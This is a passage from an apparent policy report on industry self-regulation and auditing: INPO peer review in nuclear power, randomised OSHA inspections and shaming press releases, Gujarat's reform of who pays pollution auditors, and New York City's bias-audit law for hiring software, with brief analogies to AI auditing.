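At INPO's annual conference, chief executives attend a closed session where they see operators ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The head of a badly run utility has to sit among peers who know that an accident at his plant could ruin them too. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called these companies "hostages of each other". This peer pressure depends on the group being small enough for its leaders to know one another. The Frontier Model Forum,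 an industry body for AI developers, is also that small.

Nuclear operators share financial liability as well as a reputation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, all operators contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the government's nuclear regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise that they were insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. Ellis also includes insurance rates in his list. A higher premium financially penalises a plant that INPO criticises without closing it, much like the middle levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The strength of the incentive depends on how much premiums differ, because a large utility can ignore a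 small surcharge.

INPO cannot order a plant to close, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Drawing on Rees's work, they call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators know that if they ignore INPO for long enough, they may have to deal with the NRC, which can stop them from selling electricity.

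### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of these arrangements came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had evaluated the plant repeatedly during the 1980s and privately criticised its management, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut down both working reactors after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

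Philadelphia Electric then had to convince the NRC that it could run the plant safely. Early in 1988 INPO sharply criticised the company's senior management and its recovery plans, and took its complaints to the board of directors. The company's president and chief executive left soon afterwards. The plant began to restart in 1989 under new leadership.

Peer evaluators found the problem at Peach Bottom well before the shutdown, but years of private criticism did not make the company fix it. INPO had far more influence once the reactors were idle, because every month of closure cost the company money and it needed to show that it had changed. INPO also told the directors, with the authority of the rest of the industry, that the executives who reported to them were at fault, which the NRC's order could not do alone.

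Peach Bottom is an unusual case, however, and may make private pressure look weaker than it is. If another operator quietly replaced a poor manager after a bad grade, nobody outside the industry would have heard about it. The number of such cases would be the best measure of INPO's influence, but it is confidential.

### How much credit the institute deserves

The main scholarly account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an extraordinary transformation in how American nuclear plants were run after Three Mile Island and credits much of it to self-regulation. The book explains well how INPO gained its influence, but it is much weaker evidence of how many accidents INPO prevented.

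Researchers could compare chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care, though imperfectly, but every American nuclear operator joined INPO, which left no plants to serve as matched controls. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem affects most self-regulation in concentrated industries, because nearly all the firms adopt a programme at about the same time. Researchers can therefore only compare plants before and after 1979, and much else changed that year. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls Three Mile Island the industry's first significant wake-up call and refers to fundamental problems with hardware, procedures, training and attitudes. Operators would have fixed some of these without INPO, and the NRC tightened its requirements after the accident.

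How much INPO achieved therefore depends partly on how strict the NRC was, and the NRC's critics disagree about that. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, credits NRC interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants, which would reduce INPO's share of the credit. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says the NRC gave way to the industry in the 1980s and quotes a commissioner who accused the commission's majority of hostility to its regulatory mission. If POGO is right, INPO may deserve more credit for the improvement, but it also had a less dependable regulator to back it up.

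The NRC hesitated to shut down Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes how inspectors worried about corrosion drafted an emergency shutdown order in the autumn of 2001. Senior officials held it back, partly to spare the plant's finances. In February 2002, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. Davis-Besse was also an INPO member, but peer evaluation had not uncovered the damage in time.

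King and Lenox mention two more reasons why INPO may have had an easier task than the chemical association. It had fewer companies to deal with, and government regulation limited economic competition among them. A utility that sells power in its own territory loses little by showing a neighbouring utility how it runs a reactor, whereas a chemical maker that shares its methods might be giving them to a rival.

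### Whether secrecy protects safety or the members

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out what grade INPO has given it, and neither they, their elected representatives nor investors can check whether INPO grades its members too leniently. There is some reason to worry that it does. Wallace notes that chief executives and other senior managers make up INPO's board, so the companies being evaluated help govern the evaluator. INPO's teams are informed, but they are not the outsiders King and Lenox had in mind. Secrecy also spares a badly run operator the public embarrassment that might force it to change.

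INPO's defenders reply that the evaluations would be worthless without confidentiality. Plant staff tell visiting peers about mistakes and shortcuts because they do not expect what they say to appear in a newspaper or in court. If INPO published its reports, staff would say less, lawyers would edit the drafts, and evaluators would soften their language to avoid harming a fellow operator. EPA accepted a similar argument when it promised not to ask routinely for companies' environmental audits. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by publishing some grades and withholding others.

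The reply is more convincing for nuclear power than for other industries because INPO's evaluations supplement public oversight. The NRC has its own inspectors and publishes most of their findings, so the public does not depend on INPO to learn that a plant is in trouble. Responsible Care's members also withheld a good deal of information, as the telephone tests showed, but the programme did not require independent checks for its first 15 years. Their secrecy did not lead to candour because they had no independent reviewer to confide in.

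A compromise would be to keep individual reports private but give researchers access to old grades under strict conditions. Researchers could then check whether low grades predicted later accidents or regulatory violations, which would show whether the grades measure safety. They could also check whether plants improved after receiving low grades, which would show whether operators act on them. They would still have no control group.

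## Random inspections and press releases in US workplace safety

Researchers have much better evidence on workplace safety inspections than on INPO because California's inspectors chose some targets at random, and the federal agency issued press releases under a rule that selected some employers almost at random.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces federal workplace safety standards, and some states run their own agencies, such as California's Cal/OSHA. The standards are binding, but the agencies can seldom check whether employers follow them. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they regulate (Johnson 2017, *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation*). Fines are also modest. The average was just over $5,400 per inspection (Johnson 2014, *Public Safety Announcements*), and a few very large fines pulled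 that average up.

With a 1% chance of inspection each year and an average fine of $5,400, an employer can expect to pay about $54 a year. Inspectors visit dangerous workplaces more often, so some employers face a higher expected fine, but few would buy safety equipment to avoid it. If fines were the only reason to comply, OSHA would achieve very little, and some critics have argued that it does.

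### California's random inspections

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often go where somebody has just been hurt, so inspected workplaces usually have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector visits. Because inspectors often make employers keep fuller records, an inspection can appear to cause injuries that the employer would otherwise have left out. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies with matched controls can give highly inaccurate answers.

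From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) treated this as a natural experiment in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*. They studied 409 inspected firms, each with a single site and at least ten employees, and paired each one with the uninspected firm closest in size in the same industry and part of the state. They used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, because an inspection doesn't change an employer's reasons for recording claims.

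Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the controls, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

They also looked for harm to the business:

| | Estimated change after a random inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
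| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The claim of no detectable job loss is fairly strong, since the data make it unlikely that employment fell by more than half a percent. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the data are also consistent with an 8% fall. Inspected firms were no more likely to close. By 2006, 4.4% of them had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls.

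The average firm in the study had workers' compensation costs of $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction saves about $33,000 over five years. Levine's testimony puts the saving at $98,000 to $197,000 by including indirect costs such as lost production. The larger estimate relies on an insurer's survey of business executives, so $33,000 is the more reliable figure.

Fear of another fine may explain only part of the improvement. Levine mentions that an employer might also fix the violation the inspector found, learn something from the inspector, or pay more attention to safety afterwards. The study cannot separate these effects. It also did not measure whether the threat of inspection made uninspected firms more careful. If the threat had that effect, comparing inspected with uninspected firms understates the programme's benefit.

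Cal/OSHA chose its targets at random, but the study was not quite a randomised trial because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the firms and had to find their own controls. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip selected firms, and a few skipped firms may have ended up among the controls. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence "moderate" rather than high, though it noted that injuries at the inspected and control firms had followed similar trends before the inspections.

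A later study by the same three researchers largely removes this doubt. According to Johnson's 2017 summary, they studied a federal programme that, between 2001 and 2010, randomly assigned inspections among roughly 16,000 workplaces with high injury rates. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 9%, or 2.4 per workplace, over the five years after an inspection. The researchers again found no sign of harm to the businesses.

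They also simulated different ways of choosing whom to inspect. If OSHA had inspected the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that an inspection would prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented 58% more injuries at the places it inspected. Choosing the workplaces likely to have the most violations was only slightly better than OSHA's existing method. An agency that judges its inspectors by how many violations they find may therefore send them to workplaces where inspections prevent fewer injuries.

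### Press releases above a penalty cut-off

Even well-chosen inspections reach few employers, so OSHA also tried to influence the others through publicity. Before 2009 its regional offices mostly chose when to announce penalties, and some hardly ever did. In May 2009 headquarters told them to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the rest. Only about 2% of inspections led to penalties that large. David Michaels, who headed OSHA, called the policy "regulation by shaming", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*.

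Regional staff sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In July 2012, for example, OSHA proposed penalties of $64,680 against a scrap-metal recycling centre in Moline, Illinois. It put out a press release immediately, and the *Moline Dispatch* ran a story the same day.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined whether such a release changed behaviour at other workplaces. It used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing the neighbours of employers with penalties just above the cut-off to the neighbours of those just below it. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the first, so any difference in how their neighbours behave afterwards is probably due to the publicity. Simply comparing areas with and without press releases would not show this, because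 the areas with releases also had worse employers.

Johnson compared the violations that inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. There were 0.40 fewer violations per inspection when the original penalty was just above the cut-off than when it was just below. But OSHA staff did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. To estimate the effect of an actual release, Johnson divided the difference in violations by the difference in that chance:

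0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Workplaces near an employer just below the cut-off averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of about 73%. The appendix to Johnson's paper gives the same calculation for wider areas:

| Workplaces in the same sector within | Difference in violations at the cut-off | Increase in the chance of a press release | Estimated effect of a press release |
|---|---|---|---|
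| 5 km | −0.40 | 24 points | −1.68 |
| 10 km | −0.26 | 30 points | −0.84 |
| 25 km | −0.30 | 37 points | −0.81 |
| 50 km | −0.24 | 36 points | −0.66 |

The method fails if inspectors raise penalties to push employers they dislike over the cut-off. Officials assured Johnson that this did not happen, and he tested it in the 2014 version of the paper. There were slightly more penalties at $40,000 than just below it, but the same was true at $30,000 and $50,000, probably because penalties tend to be round numbers. Employers on either side of the cut-off also had similar histories of inspections and violations. OSHA sees violations only where it inspects, so the results could also mislead if a press release changed which workplaces it visited. Johnson found no sign that releases made later inspections more or less likely.

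Johnson's finding that publicity improved compliance is convincing, but the 73% figure for workplaces within 5 km is imprecise. Given its margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a fifth to the elimination of nearly all violations. The figure is also suspiciously large, because earlier research that Johnson cites found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by only 28% to 48%. It would be odd if reading about a neighbour's penalty did more than being inspected. The estimate for all workplaces within 50 km, a fall of about 30%, is more believable and still a large effect for a press release.

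Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The number is high because a release can influence many employers at once. In slides from a 2022 talk, Johnson estimated that workplaces within 50 km of the one described in a release improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected them all. A release about a factory with few similar workplaces nearby would presumably achieve much less.

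Press releases made OSHA's inspections more valuable but could not replace them. OSHA needed an inspection to establish each violation, and only 2% of inspections reached the cut-off for publicity.

Other employers also had fewer accidents after a press release. Johnson's 2017 summary reports significantly fewer inspections prompted by a serious accident at workplaces near an employer just above the cut-off for a press release, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork.

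### Why employers responded to someone else's bad publicity

OSHA's press releases named the employer, described violations that an inspector had confirmed, and reached people who might work there. Scorecards of AI companies also name firms, but they usually aren't based on inspections. Johnson could not test how much the confirmation mattered, because every release described confirmed violations, but there is more evidence on how much the readers mattered.

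Press releases reduced violations where workers could use the information. Among workplaces within 10 km, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations in counties with many unionised workplaces and had no effect in counties with few. Johnson found a similar pattern when comparing states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Employers in strongly unionised areas improved even if their own workers had no union. Johnson concludes that employers feared workers would demand safer conditions or higher pay for dangerous work.

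This is plausible, but unions are not spread across counties at random, and heavily unionised areas differ in other ways. Unionised workers may also be more willing to complain to OSHA, so employers could still have been worried about fines. A third possibility is that employers read the releases to learn which rules inspectors cared about. Violations of the rules mentioned in a release fell by 0.22 per inspection, and so did violations of other rules, so employers did not improve only on the rules listed. But the proportional fall was larger for the listed rules, so employers may have learned something from the release.

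Local newspapers seem to have mattered too. Within 5 to 50 km, a press release led to 1.29 fewer violations where the main newspaper served a small area, but only 0.42 fewer where it served a large one. Papers serving small areas were more likely to print the story. Consistent with this, Jonas Heese and colleagues found that after a local newspaper closed, violations by nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jonas Heese on the Effects of Local Newspaper Closures on Corporate Misconduct*.

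Publicity does not always work. From 2011 the US Department of Education published annual lists of the colleges with the largest price increases. *Name and Shame* (Baker) used a similar cut-off method and found that the lists had no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment. The lists did not accuse colleges of breaking any law, and applicants could probably put less pressure on a college than workers in a union town could put on a factory.

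### Objections to publicity as a penalty

Publicity can be unfair to the employer named. Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains that employers can challenge OSHA's penalties before an independent commission and then in court. An employer that wins may no longer owe the fine, but the local paper may have printed the story months earlier. The cut-off is also arbitrary for employers near it, although a published rule would give officials less room to choose whom to embarrass. Most of the benefit comes from other employers' behaviour, so OSHA is making an example of the one it names. Some evidence suggests that named employers improved too, but that result was not statistically significant once Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

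Others worry that the effect will fade as people get used to the stories. Johnson found no clear decline over three years. Nearby workplaces had 0.42 fewer violations in the first six months after a penalty above the cut-off and 0.50 fewer in the third year, though both figures have wide margins of error. But these figures only measure how long the effect of one release lasts, and employers might still learn less from the tenth release than from the first.

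The 2014 paper has a little evidence of this. It found no detectable effect in two regions that had already been using the $40,000 cut-off for several years, where employers presumably knew about the risk of publicity. Johnson called these results very preliminary. One of the two regions included part of the South, where unions are generally weak, so workers' lack of bargaining power could explain the result just as well.

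A third objection is that some firms have no reputation to lose. The union results largely support this, if "reputation" means a firm's standing with people who can penalize it. An employer may not care what its workers read about it if they cannot bargain or easily leave.

### Rewarding good sites with fewer inspections

Since 1982, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) have instead recognised workplaces with exemplary safety systems and exempted them from some routine inspections. By 2009, VPP covered more than 2,200 sites and 800,000 workers, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

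OSHA reports that VPP sites have injury rates far below their industries' averages. Levine told Congress that this proves nothing, because a site needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Following sites over time does not solve the problem. In Levine's example, 100 firms with average injury rates adopt VPP methods that have no effect. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members' records will then show a fall from average to below average. This selection effect would exaggerate the benefits of VPP even if the methods worked.

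Official reviews focused on whether OSHA removed sites that no longer deserved their status. For *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed OSHA's files on 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The files contained no record of action by the regional staff responsible for VPP, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009). Some sites had violations related to the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. Some remained in VPP although they no longer met its standards.

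GAO also found that OSHA had not developed proper goals or measures for judging the programme's performance, according to EHS Today's *GAO* (2009). OSHA responded by announcing an evaluation. More than four years later, the Labor Department's inspector general concluded, in *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), that OSHA's controls could not ensure that only exemplary sites remained in the programme. Some sites had remained members for up to six years with injury rates above their industry's average, Safety News Alert reports.

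These reviews show that OSHA supervised VPP poorly, but they did not measure whether joining makes a workplace safer. Preparing to join may make some sites safer, and a safe site probably has fewer injuries for an inspector to prevent. But the exemption saves OSHA little effort. If inspectors would otherwise have visited 1% of the 2,200 sites each year, exempting them all frees enough time for about 22 other inspections. The true number is probably higher, because inspectors favour dangerous industries, but admitting and re-evaluating members also takes staff time.

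## Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

A regulator with too few inspectors can make firms hire private auditors. These third-party audits cost the government little, but the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, while one with a reputation for leniency may attract more. California's rules for AI auditors and the White House Accord, a voluntary 2026 agreement under which six technology companies accepted external auditors, must address the same conflict of interest. Economists tested a remedy on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

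### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulated about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits, and ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and GPCB.

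On paper the rules were strict. GPCB could cut off the water and electricity of a plant that submitted no audit and decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. This kind of rotation, which reformers often recommend, did little good here because the plant also chose the next auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Few auditors could have taken all the required measurements at those prices, so some presumably made up readings.

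Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. GPCB was unwilling to act on them, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an article by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. Industry then sued to abolish the scheme, arguing that GPCB did not follow up on the reports, and lost.

### Four changes at once

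Duflo and colleagues designed a new system with GPCB and tested it in 2009 and 2010. They included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they identified as needing an audit from a private firm. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

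In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

error = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of recheck readings

and averaged these errors into a score for each auditor, with zero meaning a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

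Each change would probably have had little effect alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no rechecks can pocket the money and keep inventing numbers. Rechecks put some pressure on auditors, but a reputation for leniency still helps them get work as long as plants do the hiring. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for laboratory tests.

The fee increase was too small to explain honest work by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by 21,000.

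### How much the auditors had been hiding

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The rechecks found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit to save money, the rechecks would have clustered there too.

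The table gives rounded figures for all pollutants, calculated from the trial's estimates:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely but did not eliminate them. For airborne particles, auditors under the new system still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, while the rechecks placed 14% there.

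Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm with itself helps address the concern that better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, since the researchers recruited from those who expressed interest. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The dishonesty therefore came largely from the terms of the job rather than from a few bad firms. A comparison of the same firms' readings with rechecks gave a less precise estimate that was not statistically significant, because there were far fewer rechecks than audits.

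The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. However, the accuracy bonus began a year after the rest. Reported pollution under the new system had been drifting down, and it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks helped. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise recheck at one plant reported more accurately at others, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those too.

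### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also not significant. Pollution can fall without bringing plants into compliance. For example, biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre in rechecks where wastewater received no further treatment after leaving the plant. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring this down to about 148, still well above the legal limit of 30.

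The reductions appear to have come almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth of the readings, probably because the worst polluters risked closure if they were audited honestly, while moderate polluters risked little more than a letter from GPCB. When GPCB's own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to disconnect the plant's utilities. Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were.

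The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Several control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the effect, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because these plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also dirty. That is a good reason to keep the readings, but the estimate depends so much on a few plants that it could easily have been smaller in another sample.

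The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted only the equipment costs of cutting pollution.

### What made honest audits possible

Rechecks work well for pollution because another team can return to the same pipe a few days later and measure the same chemical with the same equipment. If an auditor's readings are repeatedly far from the second team's, the auditor is probably lying or careless. The certifiers of Responsible Care, by contrast, judged management systems, and a second certifier might honestly disagree. A bonus for matching the second opinion could then reward auditors for guessing what the other person will write.

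Even for pollution, the audits had gaps. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. In any given year, roughly 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit, despite the threat of losing their utilities, and changing who paid the auditor did not reduce that share.

The trial also lasted only two years. The colleges had no history with the auditors they checked, but Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the two might begin to collude over a longer period.

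### Why twice as many inspections achieved little

More inspections might have done as much good as better audits if GPCB had punished plants on the basis of its own inspections. The same economists tested extra inspections in a companion trial of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. GPCB gave 481 of the plants, chosen at random, a guaranteed extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The other 479 plants had only GPCB's usual inspections.

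*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the inspection rate roughly doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The plants that responded were mainly those that would otherwise have been just over the limit, and they cut pollution just enough to get under it.

Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, explains that most plants had already installed the pollution controls GPCB required, and that these worked well when switched on. But the extra inspections found many more plants at one or two times the limit, which GPCB rarely punished severely, and no more plants at five or ten times the limit. GPCB was already visiting most of those. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten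 times.

Random inspections worked much better in California's workplaces. One likely reason is that a Californian inspector could fine an employer for an ordinary violation, while an average plant in Gujarat faced little risk of a penalty however often it was inspected. Doubling the chance of detection achieves almost nothing if detection leads only to a letter. The summary compares GPCB to a traffic authority that impounds the car of one speeding driver in a hundred, and suggests milder but more certain penalties.

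Duflo and colleagues then used the trial's results to model what would happen if GPCB chose where to send the extra inspectors. In their simulations, inspections that GPCB targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is an estimate from a model rather than an experimental result. Letting officials choose whom to inspect could also allow them to spare particular plants, a problem that random selection avoids.

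GPCB's choices were better than chance but poorly informed. It judged a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks lasting about half an hour each. Honest audits would give it three more sets of readings a year from each audited plant, and so a better idea of which plants to inspect. This may be why honest audits changed the dirtiest plants' behaviour when extra inspections did not, although neither trial tested that explanation.

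### Whether Gujarat kept the reform

GPCB approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued the revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study. The new rules required GPCB to assign auditors to plants at random, set their fees in advance and have academic experts recheck their work. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes, even though honest reporting rose sharply when the bonus began.

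Random assignment of auditors was still in use in 2020. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that GPCB would allot that year's auditors "through randomization" despite the pandemic.

Implementation has been less impressive. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits government bodies, examined reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, notes that only six of these reports included the plant's total emissions to the air, and five of those totals were miscalculated. Auditors' readings also did not match those from GPCB's inspections and from continuous monitors. GPCB had not challenged the auditors about the missing totals, and the public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that "the very purpose" of the scheme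 "is defeated".

That verdict is probably too harsh. The state government replied that the law limits the concentration of pollutants rather than the total, so an honest audit could leave the total out. Readings taken on different days can also differ without anyone lying. Rechecks should still catch these mismatches, but GPCB was badly placed to pursue them. The state abolished 223 of GPCB's posts in 2018, leaving 505, after its workload had grown several times over in a decade. A regulator needs far more staff to follow up suspicious reports than to keep assigning auditors at random.

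The idea has spread anyway to India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025. The rules provide for assigning auditors at random and are meant to supplement regulators' own monitoring, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in how authority is allocated could undermine the auditors' credibility.

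Under a notice from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), plants in the state's "Orange" category could already avoid routine inspection by submitting a yearly audit from an auditor whom the board picked at random. This was riskier than the approach tested in Gujarat, where honest audits were added to inspections by a regulator known to shut down the worst offenders. The Gujarat trial offers no evidence that audits can replace routine inspections.

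## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software. Gujarat's regulator could at least work out which plants owed it an audit, but New York cannot easily do the same for employers, because they judge for themselves whether the law covers them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to count how many employers complied. They report that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

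### What employers must do

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

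The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

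The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though it may be higher because failing to notify applicants is a further violation. These are substantial sums for a small company, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and the law gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit.

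All these duties fall on employers, although most of them lease the software from a developer. A developer may commission an audit and share it with customers but does not have to, partly because the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. The law therefore leaves testing to employers and their auditors, who usually cannot examine the tool's inner workings or training data, rather than to the developer, who knows how the tool works.

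### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's narrow definition, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and a recruiter's opinion therefore doesn't need an audit, but another employer using the same software does if it gives the score 51% of the weight.

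An employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to file its reasons with the city, and DCWP keeps no central public collection of audits. Regulators often let firms make the first judgement about whether a rule applies to them. That is a larger problem with this law because whether it applies depends on how much weight a company gives the software's score, which neither applicants nor researchers can observe.

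### Searching 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues searched for audits and notices in October and November 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for them as a determined job seeker might. For each of 391 employers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on the company's website, LinkedIn page and Indeed page. The researchers checked the students' findings and then asked the employers whether the search had missed anything, which turned up two more audits.

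Only 18 of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The number of notices is probably too low, because employers may send them by post or email, and the students would not have received those without applying for jobs. The number of audits may overstate how common they are among employers in general. The researchers sampled mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, but they also included employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search.

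A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits. They looked for all those that employers, developers and auditors had published up to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### What a missing audit can mean

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not apply. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it has hidden or put where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance." Outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to.

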